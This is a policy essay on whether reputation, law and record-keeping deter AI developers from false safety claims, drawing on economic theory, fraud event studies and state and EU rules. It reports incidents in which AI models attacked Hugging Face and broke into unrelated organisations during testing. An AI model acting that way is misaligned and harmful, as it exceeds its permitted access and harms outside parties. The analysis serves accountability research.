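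Comparing the two companies does not isolate the effect either, because they made their disclosures nine days apart. A customer who wanted to leave OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face soon learned that Anthropic's models had broken into organisations too. If buyers trusted both companies less but still needed a frontier model, their distrust might barely have affected revenue.

Customers evidently did not leave Anthropic in large numbers. According to Business Today, the company warned that many of its large clients had no long-term contracts, so they could have left quickly. The Indian Express reports that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September. But most of that year came before the disclosure, and a customer can spend more while trusting the company less.

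A company can also lose the goodwill of investors. In early October, more than two months after the disclosure, prospective buyers still thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. Some cut their estimates to about $1.5 trillion only after the company gave them financial details, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that estimates fell again after technology shares dropped sharply on 5 November. The timing suggests that investors were responding to the company's finances and the market more than to safety. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, 16 weeks after the disclosure, and raised more than any previous stock market debut. The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price.

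If Anthropic had listed its shares before July, its share price on 30 July would have been the clearest measure of what investors thought of the news, as Philip Morris's was after the 1996 Jacksonville verdict. Anthropic's next disclosure of this kind will have a similar measure, but OpenAI's may not, because OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

In October, according to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue (its current sales rate extended over a year) had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, through the end of November, and that the company was running nearly 20 per cent below its own projections for the quarter. OpenAI had decided to hold back GPT-6.1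 Astra before those months, so caution about safety may have reduced its sales by leaving it without its best new model. It had also cut prices on its cheaper models, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in late September. Any of these could have kept revenue flat even if no customers had lost trust in OpenAI.

OpenAI also raised less money than it had hoped. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company cut its target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion, as investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. Its valuation of $1.25 trillion was below the $1.4 trillion it had wanted but 47 per cent above its March valuation.

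### False claims that nobody has caught

The table of AI claims, like the table of greenwashing cases, omits false claims that nobody has detected yet, so it probably makes exposure look faster than it is. All its claims date from April 2026 or later, so by early December none could have taken more than about eight months to be contradicted.

The July disclosures began when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Its announcement helped lead to OpenAI's admission on 21 July, which led Anthropic to search its own records. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the break-ins, and was still trying to contact the third. If Hugging Face had not detected the attack, these organisations might never have learned of the break-ins, and the "very low" rating might have stood for much longer.

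Anthropic's search missed the January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6, so it caught at most three-quarters of the incidents that Anthropic now knows about. The January incident stayed hidden for about seven months, during which Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. In February, when the incident had not yet been noticed, Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible".

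Including only quotable claims introduces a different bias. Anthropic appears in four of the five rows partly because it publishes a risk rating with each major model, searched its test records for failures and announced what it found. A developer that publishes only vague assurances, or keeps no searchable records, will not appear at all. Counting contradicted claims would therefore make the most open companies look the least honest, and a company could look better by publishing less. A fairer comparison would also consider how many specific claims each developer makes and how hard anyone has tried to disprove them.

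## How delay changes the reputational cost of a false claim

A company that makes a false safety claim gains from it immediately but loses reputation only if someone exposes it. The longer exposure takes, the less that loss counts against the gain when the company decides what to say. Rapid turnover also shrinks the gain for AI developers, since a false claim about a model that leads the field for seven weeks, the recent median, probably earns less than one about a cigarette sold for decades. Whether the smaller gain outweighs the weaker deterrent depends mainly on how long customers hold an old model's failings against its developer.

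### Why honesty has to be profitable

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what would keep a seller honest if customers could not judge its product until after they bought it, no court enforced its promises, and its managers cared only about money. They assumed that customers tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses the rest in the next period.

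Even customers this well informed cannot expect honesty at an ordinary competitive price. Competition pushes the price of a good product down to what it costs to make, so an honest firm has no extra profit to lose if its customers leave. It can earn more by making the cheapest version and selling it once at the price of the good one. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay more than the cheapest version is worth, so firms stop making the good one.

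The firm therefore needs a price above its costs, which gives it a stream of profit to lose. Klein and Leffler show that it will stay honest as long as

(profit from one period of cheating) ÷ (profit from one period of honesty) < (1 + r) ÷ r

where r is the interest rate for one period. At 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 21. A firm that earns $1 million a period honestly would therefore cheat only if it could make more than $21 million before its customers found out.

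High profits normally attract competitors, who drive prices down. In Klein and Leffler's account, customers distrust any firm whose prices are too low to give it a reason to be honest, so competitors instead spend money on things that are worthless to anyone else, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. This spending uses up the extra profit and serves as collateral, because a firm that cheats loses the value of what it bought. Equipment that the firm cannot resell has the same effect. By this reasoning, a data centre is poor collateral for an AI developer's promises, because another company could rent it. A trained model is better collateral, since few people would pay for it if they distrusted the developer, but a model that its developer plans to retire after a year would soon lose most of its value anyway.

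Klein and Leffler also considered a firm whose last day of business everyone knows. On that day it has no future sales to lose, so it cheats whatever the price. Customers expect this and pay only for the cheapest version, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. If customers know only that the firm will close at some point, a high price can still keep it honest.

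AI developers publish the earliest dates on which they may retire their models, so this argument would apply to AI if customers treated each model as a separate seller. A developer would then have little reason to be truthful about a model in its last months. The argument fails if customers judge the company, which expects to sell another model next year.

Klein and Leffler's theory is more useful for identifying when lying would be profitable than for describing people who have been deceived. Customers in their model know production costs, so they can work out when a firm would cheat, and no firm ever fools them. Smokers in 1954 had no such information about the cigarette companies. Many were also addicted and might have kept buying cigarettes even after learning the truth, which would have reduced the companies' loss from exposure.

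### What slow exposure adds to the price

The profit needed to keep a seller honest grows with the time customers take to discover the truth. Shapiro calculated by how much in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), later published as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983).

Suppose a product of quality q costs c(q) to make, and the worst version that a firm can get away with costs c(q₀). If customers discover the quality one period after buying, the price has to be

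p(q) = c(q) + r × (c(q) − c(q₀))

The second part is the premium, the extra amount customers pay for honesty. A firm that stays honest earns p(q) − c(q) every period, which at interest rate r is worth (1 + r) ÷ r times a single payment. A firm that cheats and leaves the market earns p(q) − c(q₀) once. Shapiro's price makes the two values equal. The price cannot rise higher because new firms would enter. They have to sell good products at the lowest price until customers trust them, and the premium exactly repays that early loss.

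If customers take n periods to discover the quality, Shapiro's equations imply a premium of

((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) × (c(q) − c(q₀))

The table applies this to an invented product that costs $100 to make well and $60 to make badly, at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year.

| Time until customers discover the quality | Premium | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.49 | $100.49 |
| 1 year | $2.00 | $102.00 |
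| 10 years | $25.16 | $125.16 |
| 44 years | $302.29 | $402.29 |

If a false claim took a year to expose, customers could easily afford the premium needed to keep a firm honest. With a delay of 44 years, roughly the time it took to bring the tobacco companies to account, an honest firm would have to charge four times its costs. Few customers would pay that, so reputation alone could not keep firms honest.

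Customers may also fail to discover the truth at all. If they have only a one-in-five chance each year of learning what they bought, Shapiro's method gives a premium of 25 per cent of the cost difference, or $10 instead of $2. He adds that the problem is worse when a firm makes its product infrequently. If the same firm released a new product every three months, each with a one-in-five chance of discovery, the premium would fall to about $2.45. This favours the repeated-test hypothesis, provided every release gives outsiders a new chance to discover the truth.

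Shapiro also found that a minimum quality standard lowers the premium, because it limits how much a firm can save by cheating. If the law required the invented firm to spend at least $80 on each product, the one-year premium would halve to $1. Compulsory safety tests could likewise strengthen reputational deterrence by limiting how much a developer saves when it skimps. Shapiro also notes that a standard hurts people who would rather buy a product below it and no longer can.

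### Customers with short memories

Klein and Leffler first assumed that customers never forget. They then noted that if customers do forget, or if new customers don't know about past cheating, firms gain more from cheating and so need a higher price to stay honest. If buyers look only at current models, AI companies have both problems, because fast-growing companies also constantly gain customers who never used the old models.

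Liu and Skrzypacz, in *Limited Records and Reputation*, studied a long-lived seller whose successive customers can see only its last few periods of behaviour. If the record covers four periods, a seller that cheated five periods ago looks the same as one that never cheated. They found that this limit changes the seller's behaviour dramatically. In later work on the same problem, they found that customers may gradually come to trust a seller even though they know it is an opportunist. Each customer expects to buy before the seller exploits its good name, and later customers who know less bear the loss.

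AI buyers might reason similarly. A business could doubt a developer's safety claims and still buy its best model, expecting to switch to another before anything goes wrong.

People's attention may also fade gradually instead of stopping at a fixed date. In the thesis *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, customers look at a random sample of the seller's past and are less likely to pick older periods. If the chance of picking a period falls quickly enough with its age, the seller always does whatever is most profitable at the time. The threshold is "fairly lax", so memory does not have to fade very fast to remove the incentive to behave well.

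A shared company name does not necessarily solve this. In *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, Rasmusen (2012) extended Klein and Leffler's theory to firms that sell several products under one name. He found that a firm can use its reputation for one product to vouch for another only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. A likely reason is that a competitive firm earns just enough from each product to keep it honest about that product, with nothing extra to guarantee a second. Cheating on both at once would also raise the firm's gain along with its loss.

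No AI developer has held the lead for long since GPT-4, so few have anything like a monopoly. A company's name can still help customers remember an old failure, but Rasmusen's result gives reason to doubt that the name alone would make the company's next claim credible.

### When a false claim pays

The following inequality combines these ideas. It is only an illustration, and it does not appear in any of the works above. A false claim is deterred when

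p·F·e^(−(r+f)T) ≥ g·(1 − e^(−rL))/r

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that someone exposes the claim |
| F | Loss on exposure, if customers blame the company in full |
| T | Years from the claim to its exposure |
| r | Yearly interest rate |
| f | Rate at which blame fades |
| g | Extra profit per year from the false claim |
| L | Years for which that extra profit lasts |

The left-hand side is the company's expected loss, valued on the day it makes the claim. At 5 per cent interest, losing a dollar in a year costs the company 95 cents today, and losing a dollar in 44 years costs it 11 cents. Fading blame reduces the loss further. The right-hand side is today's value of the extra profit over L years.

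Dividing both sides by g expresses the answer in years of extra profit. If the answer is 3, for example, the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss must be at least three years of extra profit. The table uses an interest rate of 5 per cent. Every input is an assumption, though the delays and the seven weeks roughly match the historical cases and recent AI releases.

| Case | T | L | Blame | p·F needed |
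|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 44 years | 44 years | Does not fade | About 160 years' gain |
| Volkswagen | 6 years | 6 years | Does not fade | About 7 years' gain |
| AI model, blame stays with the company | 1 year | 7 weeks | Does not fade | 0.14 years' gain |
| AI model, blame fades | 1 year | 7 weeks | Halves every 3 months | About 2.3 years' gain |
| AI model, blame fades and new customers stay | 1 year | 1 year | Halves every 3 months | About 16 years' gain |

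At a discount rate of 5 per cent, 44 years of extra profit is worth 17.8 years' profit today, and each dollar of the eventual loss is worth 11.1 cents. Dividing 17.8 by 0.111 gives the tobacco figure of about 160. Setting f at zero is reasonable for tobacco because the companies were still selling cigarettes when the deception came to light.

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a business that earns the same profit every year for ever is worth 20 years' profit, which is the most it can lose through damage to its reputation. Even if exposure had been certain and had destroyed the tobacco companies, it would have deterred them only if the false claim brought in less than an eighth of their yearly profit. Had their documents come out after ten years, when the Surgeon General reported that smoking caused disease, the loss needed to deter them would have been about 13 years' gain from the claim,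 and they would have had far more reason to be honest.

### Why a short model life cuts both ways

If customers blame the company in full, rapid turnover makes a false claim much easier to deter, because the company has less time to profit from the claim, which can still damage everything it sells later. Seven weeks of extra profit is worth 0.134 of a year's gain. The loss comes a year later, so to deter the company it must be about 5 per cent larger, or 0.14 of a year's gain. If the model had kept its lead for the whole year, the loss would have to be just over one year's gain, about seven times as much.

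Fading blame can reverse this. If blame halves every three months, only a sixteenth remains after a year, so the required loss is 16 times as large and rises from 0.14 to about 2.3 years' gain. The escape hypothesis is stronger still if the false claim wins customers who stay after the model has lost its lead, perhaps because they have built their software around the developer's models or don't want to switch. The company then profits for the whole year, and the required loss rises to about 16 years' gain.

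Suppose a false claim earns a developer an extra $100 million a year and has a one-in-five chance of being exposed after a year. To make the lie unprofitable, the loss on exposure would have to be at least $71 million if blame stays with the company, $1.1 billion if blame halves every three months, and $8.2 billion if blame halves at that rate and the new customers also stay. The same claim can therefore be unprofitable or very profitable, depending on what customers do afterwards.

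The result depends most on how quickly blame fades. If blame halves every year, deterring a claim that is profitable for seven weeks takes a loss equal to 0.28 years of gain. If it halves every six months, the loss must equal 0.56 years of gain. If it halves in less than about four months, the fading outweighs the shorter gain, and the claim is harder to deter than one about a model that leads for a whole year and whose maker customers never forgive.

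By contrast, the interest rate hardly matters for AI, because the delay is only a year. Doubling the rate to 10 per cent raises the tobacco answer from 160 to about 800 years' gain, but the simplest AI answer only from 0.14 to 0.15. Even if a developer cared much more about this year than next because it feared losing a race with its rivals, an interest rate of 100 per cent would raise the AI answer only to 0.34.

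Faster checking would matter more. Opus 4.7's "very low" risk rating stood for 105 days before Anthropic disclosed evidence against it. If a false claim lasted that long and blame halved every three months, the required loss for a model that led for seven weeks would be 0.30 years of gain, compared with 2.3 years if exposure took a year. If the new customers stayed until the exposure, the required loss would be 0.64 years of gain after 105 days and 16 after a year.

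A company that repeats a false claim with each release also keeps its extra profit for longer. But if someone exposes the pattern, the latest claim is about a product that customers are using now, so they have less reason to forget. The inequality is therefore most worrying for a lie about a single model that the company retires before anyone can check the claim.

### Limits of the calculation

The chance of exposure and the delay are separate in the inequality, but they affect each other. Exposure becomes less likely once the developer retires the model, although a court could still obtain the company's records or an employee could leak them.

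The loss from exposure is also hard to estimate, and the sales that OpenAI and Anthropic reported after their July disclosures do not measure it. Suppose a proven lie would cost a developer a tenth of all its future profit, which at 5 per cent interest equals two years' profit. If blame fades, new customers stay, and the chance of exposure is one in five, a false claim would be profitable whenever it raised yearly profit by more than about 2.4 per cent.

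This probably understates what a growing company has to lose. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm expecting its sales to grow needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because cheating would cost it larger profits later. AI developers are growing fast, and investors value them mainly for future profits. A developer that expects to dominate the industry therefore has a strong reason to protect its reputation, while one that expects to fall behind has more reason to exaggerate because it has less to lose.

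The inequality also omits harm to rivals. Klein and Leffler note that if customers cannot tell which firm made a product, one firm's cheating damages the whole industry, and no firm bears the full loss from its dishonesty. AI customers know whose model they are using. But if a scandal at one developer makes them distrust all AI companies equally, they have no reason to switch to a rival, so the developer at fault loses less.

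### What fraud does to a company's share price

Event studies are one way to measure reputational losses. Researchers compare the change in a company's share price on the day of bad news with the change in the market as a whole, and treat the difference as investors' estimate of what the news will cost the company. They then subtract the costs they can identify, such as fines, and attribute the rest to lost reputation.

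Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, measured how much market value companies lost when their financial fraud was exposed. They examined all 585 companies against which American authorities took action between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their accounts, and followed the cases until November 2005. Across the days when the public learned something new about a case, such as a company's admission, an investigation or a lawsuit, the 384 companies with enough share price and accounting data lost an average of 38 per cent of their market value.

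They divided the fall into three parts.

| Cause of the fall | Share of the total loss | Loss per dollar of inflated value |
|---|---|---|
| Investors learn what the company is really worth | 24.5 per cent | $1.00 |
| Fines, settlements and other legal penalties | 8.8 per cent | $0.36 |
| Lost reputation | 66.6 per cent | $2.71 |

Karpoff and colleagues define reputational loss as the fall in a company's expected future income because customers buy less and suppliers, lenders and investors demand better terms. This loss was more than seven and a half times the legal penalties. It was larger for companies that depended more on informal promises, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts. Companies that survived the legal process had a reputational loss of $3.83 for every dollar of inflated value.

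Losses varied widely between the companies. The mean loss in market value was $397 million, but the median was only $21 million, so a small number of very large cases account for most of the total. The researchers think they underestimated the losses, because many of the worst-hit companies left the stock market before their cases ended. About a third of the companies filed for bankruptcy, and the study counts falls in market value only on particular days.

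These penalties would deter a company only if it thought its chance of being caught was high enough. A company that gains $1 if it escapes and loses $3.08 in combined legal and reputational losses if it is caught would break even at about a one-in-four chance of being caught. Over the period, there were 40 per cent as many enforcement cases as companies that corrected their accounts, which suggests that the chance might have been high enough. But Karpoff and colleagues call this estimate very rough, and it leaves out any company that lied and never corrected its accounts.

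The average company's case lasted more than 50 months, but its shares fell by 25 per cent on the day of the first revealing event, compared with 5 per cent when the authorities announced the outcome. For a safety claim, the delay that affects reputation is therefore probably the time until the first convincing evidence appears, and a court ruling years later may add little.

### Why pollution costs companies less reputation

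The results for environmental violations are very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies' shares fell when the public learned that they had broken environmental law, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. It concluded that legal penalties, rather than reputational losses, deter polluters.

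A study of 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000 found that share values fell by an average of 1.69 per cent on the first reports of an allegation and 1.58 per cent on the announcement of formal charges, according to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager. Where the penalties were known, fines or damages averaged $13.2 million, and the cost of complying with the law or cleaning up averaged $93.6 million. These legal costs averaged 2.26 per cent of a company's market value, while the shares fell by only 0.62 per cent. Investors may have expected some of the costs before the news.

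Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. They also found no significant reputational penalty on average in more recent cases, in which share prices fell less than in the earlier ones. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the second was not fully independent, but it tested the finding on new data.

The difference probably depends on who is harmed. A company that falsifies its accounts deceives the investors and lenders it depends on, who can charge it more or refuse to deal with it. A company that pollutes a river mostly harms people downstream, and its customers can still buy a product that works as well as before. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the polluter has not broken its promise to its customers.

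Volkswagen's diesel fraud involved both pollution and deception of customers. Its cars broke limits on air pollution, so its victims included people who breathed the fumes. But the company also told buyers that the cars met American standards, which makes the case closer to fraud. Buyers had reason to distrust its next claim about emissions and to worry about what a repair would do to their cars. If the pattern in these studies holds, Volkswagen should have lost more trust than an ordinary polluter. The size of a fall in its share price could not prove this by itself, because investors would also have accounted for fines, lawsuits and the cost of fixing the cars.

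### Which safety claims reputation can protect

The event studies suggest that reputational deterrence is strongest for false claims that harm the people who buy AI products. A parent who pays for a chatbot because its maker falsely calls it safe for teenagers has been deceived about the product itself and can cancel the subscription. If an AI agent deletes a business's files, the business can switch suppliers and warn others.

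Many of the most serious claims are about preventing harm to people other than the customer. If a developer overstates how well its safeguards stop people from making biological weapons, the potential victims are the public, and most customers would never notice because they would get the same help with their spreadsheets. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Customers might worry that an agent would do the same to them, but they were not the victims. A false claim of this kind is closer to pollution, which harms outsiders, and if the comparison holds, deterrence will have to come mostly from legal penalties.

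Investors could change this if they saw safety failures as a threat to the whole business. Catastrophic misuse of a model could bring lawsuits, new regulation or a ban, and a company that had lied about its safeguards would suffer most. A false statement in a prospectus also deceives investors directly, as false accounts do, so the fraud results may apply better to a listed developer than to a private one.

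Both sets of studies concentrate on how investors react when the news comes out, so they do not measure how quickly blame fades. They also do not compare companies that were still selling the faulty product with companies that had replaced it. A better test would compare similar safety failures that became public at different times after a model's replacement. If customers and investors reacted just as strongly to failures revealed long after the replacement, developers could not escape blame by releasing new models.

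The fraud study's findings could also discourage developers from publishing their own failures. The researchers identified the first revealing event in 371 cases, and in 194 of them it was the company's own disclosure of accounting irregularities. Those companies' shares fell by 25.5 per cent on average, almost the same as for all the cases. Investors did not treat companies that confessed more leniently, although the study includes only companies that the authorities later pursued, so it would miss any that confessed and were not pursued.

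A harsher reaction to exposure does not always deter false claims more strongly. An AI developer can often find evidence against its own claims by searching its test records, as Anthropic did in July 2026, and outsiders may have no other way to learn of it. If the developer expects heavy losses from publishing what it finds, it has less reason to search. If the loss from exposure doubles but the chance of exposure halves, the deterrent is no stronger. Evaluators who can read the records, and whose reports the developer cannot block, would make it harder for the developer to avoid exposure by not searching.

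## Laws and records that still apply after a model is withdrawn

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that penalise large AI developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer can still be penalised after retiring the model. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. But the maximum penalties are very small compared with the companies' revenue, and the laws require developers to keep few of the records that would prove a claim false. Outsiders usually cannot test a model after its developer has withdrawn it.

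### Why a penalty can outlast the model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and may not make false statements about whether they follow it.

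A company breaks this rule when it makes the statement, and the penalty applies whether or not the model is still on sale. The act defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model or started to, and it counts storing a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk. A company that has switched off a model but kept its weights is still covered by both definitions.

California's attorney general could seek a penalty for a past statement even if the company had stopped selling the model and making the claim. This is an advantage over the tobacco case, in which Judge Kessler could act only against future fraud.

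Suppose Larkfield had made its false claim about Lark 4 a year later, when the law applied, and was large enough to face the penalty. The attorney general could use the university team's finding even though the team published it after Larkfield retired the model. He would also have to show that the claim concerned attacks serious enough to count as catastrophic. Larkfield might then rely on an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general would probably need Larkfield's own test records to answer that defence.

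The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so a company that sincerely believed a careless claim could still face a penalty. This test could be hard to apply to the "very low" risk rating on Anthropic's Opus 5 card. Some of Anthropic's staff already knew about the break-ins when it published the card. Because the law applies to the company, a court might consider what Anthropic as a whole knew, even if the people who wrote the card did not know about the break-ins. But Anthropic could argue that the label is too vague to be proven false.

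### What the three states require

The Californian law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full information for five years. The law gives nobody a specific right to inspect that information, so the attorney general would have to use general legal powers to demand it.

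The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these rules, including the five-year period. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules and require more reporting. The act covers only models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, and a company might argue that a retired model is none of these. That argument looks weak if the model was on sale in New York when the company made the claim, but the act does not specify which date counts.

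The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). According to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), an August 2025 version of California's bill would have made developers keep audit reports for five years, but the final law did not require audits.

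The Illinois auditors must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make their pay depend on the result. They check compliance with a section of the act that includes the ban on false statements, so an audit could uncover a misleading system card. They can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the state is entitled only to the redacted version.

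The developer must keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If this means the audited model, Anthropic could destroy the report about six years and two months after a typical release, since its models have a median life of 14 months. If it means any frontier model, Anthropic would have to keep the report until five years after it withdrew its last one.

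| Law or agreement | Records | Minimum time | Who may see them | Penalty for a false claim about a retired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Information removed from published safety documents | 5 years | Nobody by right | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Information removed from published safety documents | 5 years | Nobody by right, but the new office can demand more reporting | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
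| Illinois | Removed information and the full audit report | 5 years, or 5 years after deployment ends for the audit report | Auditors see the full documents; the state sees a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code of practice | Technical documentation of each model | 10 years | The EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model | Fines for breaching the AI Act or misleading the regulator |
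| White House accord | None | None | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | None |

None of the three state laws expressly requires a developer to keep the raw transcripts of its tests. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching such transcripts. A company that deleted its transcripts after a few months might therefore destroy the best evidence against its own claims without breaking these laws. The tobacco companies' most damaging papers were also internal research, which survived for decades in company files. Once someone sues, a court can order a company to preserve its documents, but Philip Morris executives broke such an order.

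Employees may remember information about a withdrawn model that is no longer in the company's files. In California and Illinois, a developer cannot use a contract to stop staff who handle serious safety risks from telling the attorney general that it "has violated" the law. That wording covers past statements about a retired model. A confidentiality agreement like the one Jeffrey Wigand signed with Brown & Williamson could not lawfully prevent such a report. The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists, and New York's act has no equivalent section.

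### Small penalties and short deadlines

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the amounts are small. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $7.7 million an hour, so a $1 million fine would equal roughly eight minutes of revenue. In the earlier example, deterring a false claim that earns $100 million a year required a loss of $71 million even if blame never faded, which is far more than a single state penalty.

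Legislators in California and New York had first proposed larger penalties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments to the state's bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. New York reduced its penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The fines could add up if courts treated every repetition of a claim as a separate violation. A state's finding that a company had lied might also damage the company's reputation or help people suing under other laws, which all three acts leave in place.

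The acts set no deadline for suing, so each state's general rules would probably apply. Section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure gives the state one year to sue for a penalty created by statute. The usual limits for such penalties are three years in New York and two in Illinois, although Illinois courts often exempt the state when it is protecting the public. Courts would also have to decide whether the time runs from when the statement was made or from when it was discovered.

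If California's one-year deadline to sue ran from the date of the statement, a company could escape the penalty while the model was still on sale. Lawsuits over all five AI claims that developers' disclosures contradicted in 2026 could still have met that deadline, because the longest lag between claim and contradiction was 105 days. Of the four greenwashing cases, only TotalEnergies faced a lawsuit within a year of its claim. A company that repeats a claim in its next system card makes a new statement, which starts a new one-year period. The state could also sue under California's unfair competition law, which allows four years.

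### The European Union's longer memory

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models.

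Companies that sign the code must keep documentation of each model, such as its technical specifications, data sources and computing power, for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must provide it on request to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, and to companies that build products on the models, but they do not have to publish it.

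They also have to keep assessing a model after its release. In the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that evaluations are integral "along the entire model lifecycle". They must update a model's safety report if they have good reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must also generally update it every six months. But an Opus model is Anthropic's newest for only about two months, so it may no longer be among the company's most capable when the six-monthly update is due.

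Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not require the model to still be on sale. Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was about $33 billion, so a 3 per cent fine on that amount alone would be about $1 billion, enough to deter the false claim in the earlier example. But the fine is for breaching the Act or giving the Commission misleading information, so someone objecting to a false advertising claim would have to rely on consumer law, as the campaign groups did against TotalEnergies.

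Some models will be withdrawn before the Commission can enforce the rules on them. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission can enforce them only from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, three days after enforcement began for new models. It had retired the older Opus 4 in June 2026, more than 13 months before the Commission can enforce the rules on models of that age. The ten-year documents may still be useful, but interface's *From Code to Compliance* warns that the code's success will depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it.

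### Whether the records would outlast past deceptions

The retention periods are long enough to cover the AI exposures recorded so far, but not most of the historical ones. In the table, each period is assumed to start with the claim. The Illinois figure is for a model that stays on sale for 14 months.

| Case | Exposure lag | 5 years (California, New York) | 6 years 2 months (Illinois audit report) | 10 years (EU code) |
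|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 risk rating | 105 days | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| TotalEnergies | 4 years 5 months | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| DWS | 4 years 8 months | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Volkswagen | About 6 years | Gone | Kept | Kept |
| Exxon | 18 years | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Tobacco companies | 40 years 4 months | Gone | Gone | Gone |

California and New York set minimum periods for keeping records, and a company may keep them for longer. Official findings in the TotalEnergies and DWS cases came only a few months inside the five-year limit, although investigators had started work years earlier. An AI deception that stayed secret for as long as Volkswagen's could therefore outlast the required records.

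### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls are effective, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

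The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The four commitments don't require the auditor's findings to be published, and they set no retention period or penalty. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

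A company could still get into legal trouble by lying about the accord. If it falsely announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk, it could break the Californian law, and a listed company could also face a claim from investors. But a company that ignored the accord and said nothing about it would not face a case of this kind.

### Whether anyone could test a retired model

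A court can compare a retired model's system card with company documents. But an outsider needs the model itself to repeat a test, and Anthropic warns that requests to a retired model fail.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all the models it releases, and of those it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also provides for a report on each model it withdraws, including an interview with the model about its development and use. The company called this a "small and low-cost first step". Its stated reasons included research on past models, some users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have welfare, but not checking its own safety claims. The promise to keep the weights does not include letting outsiders use them.

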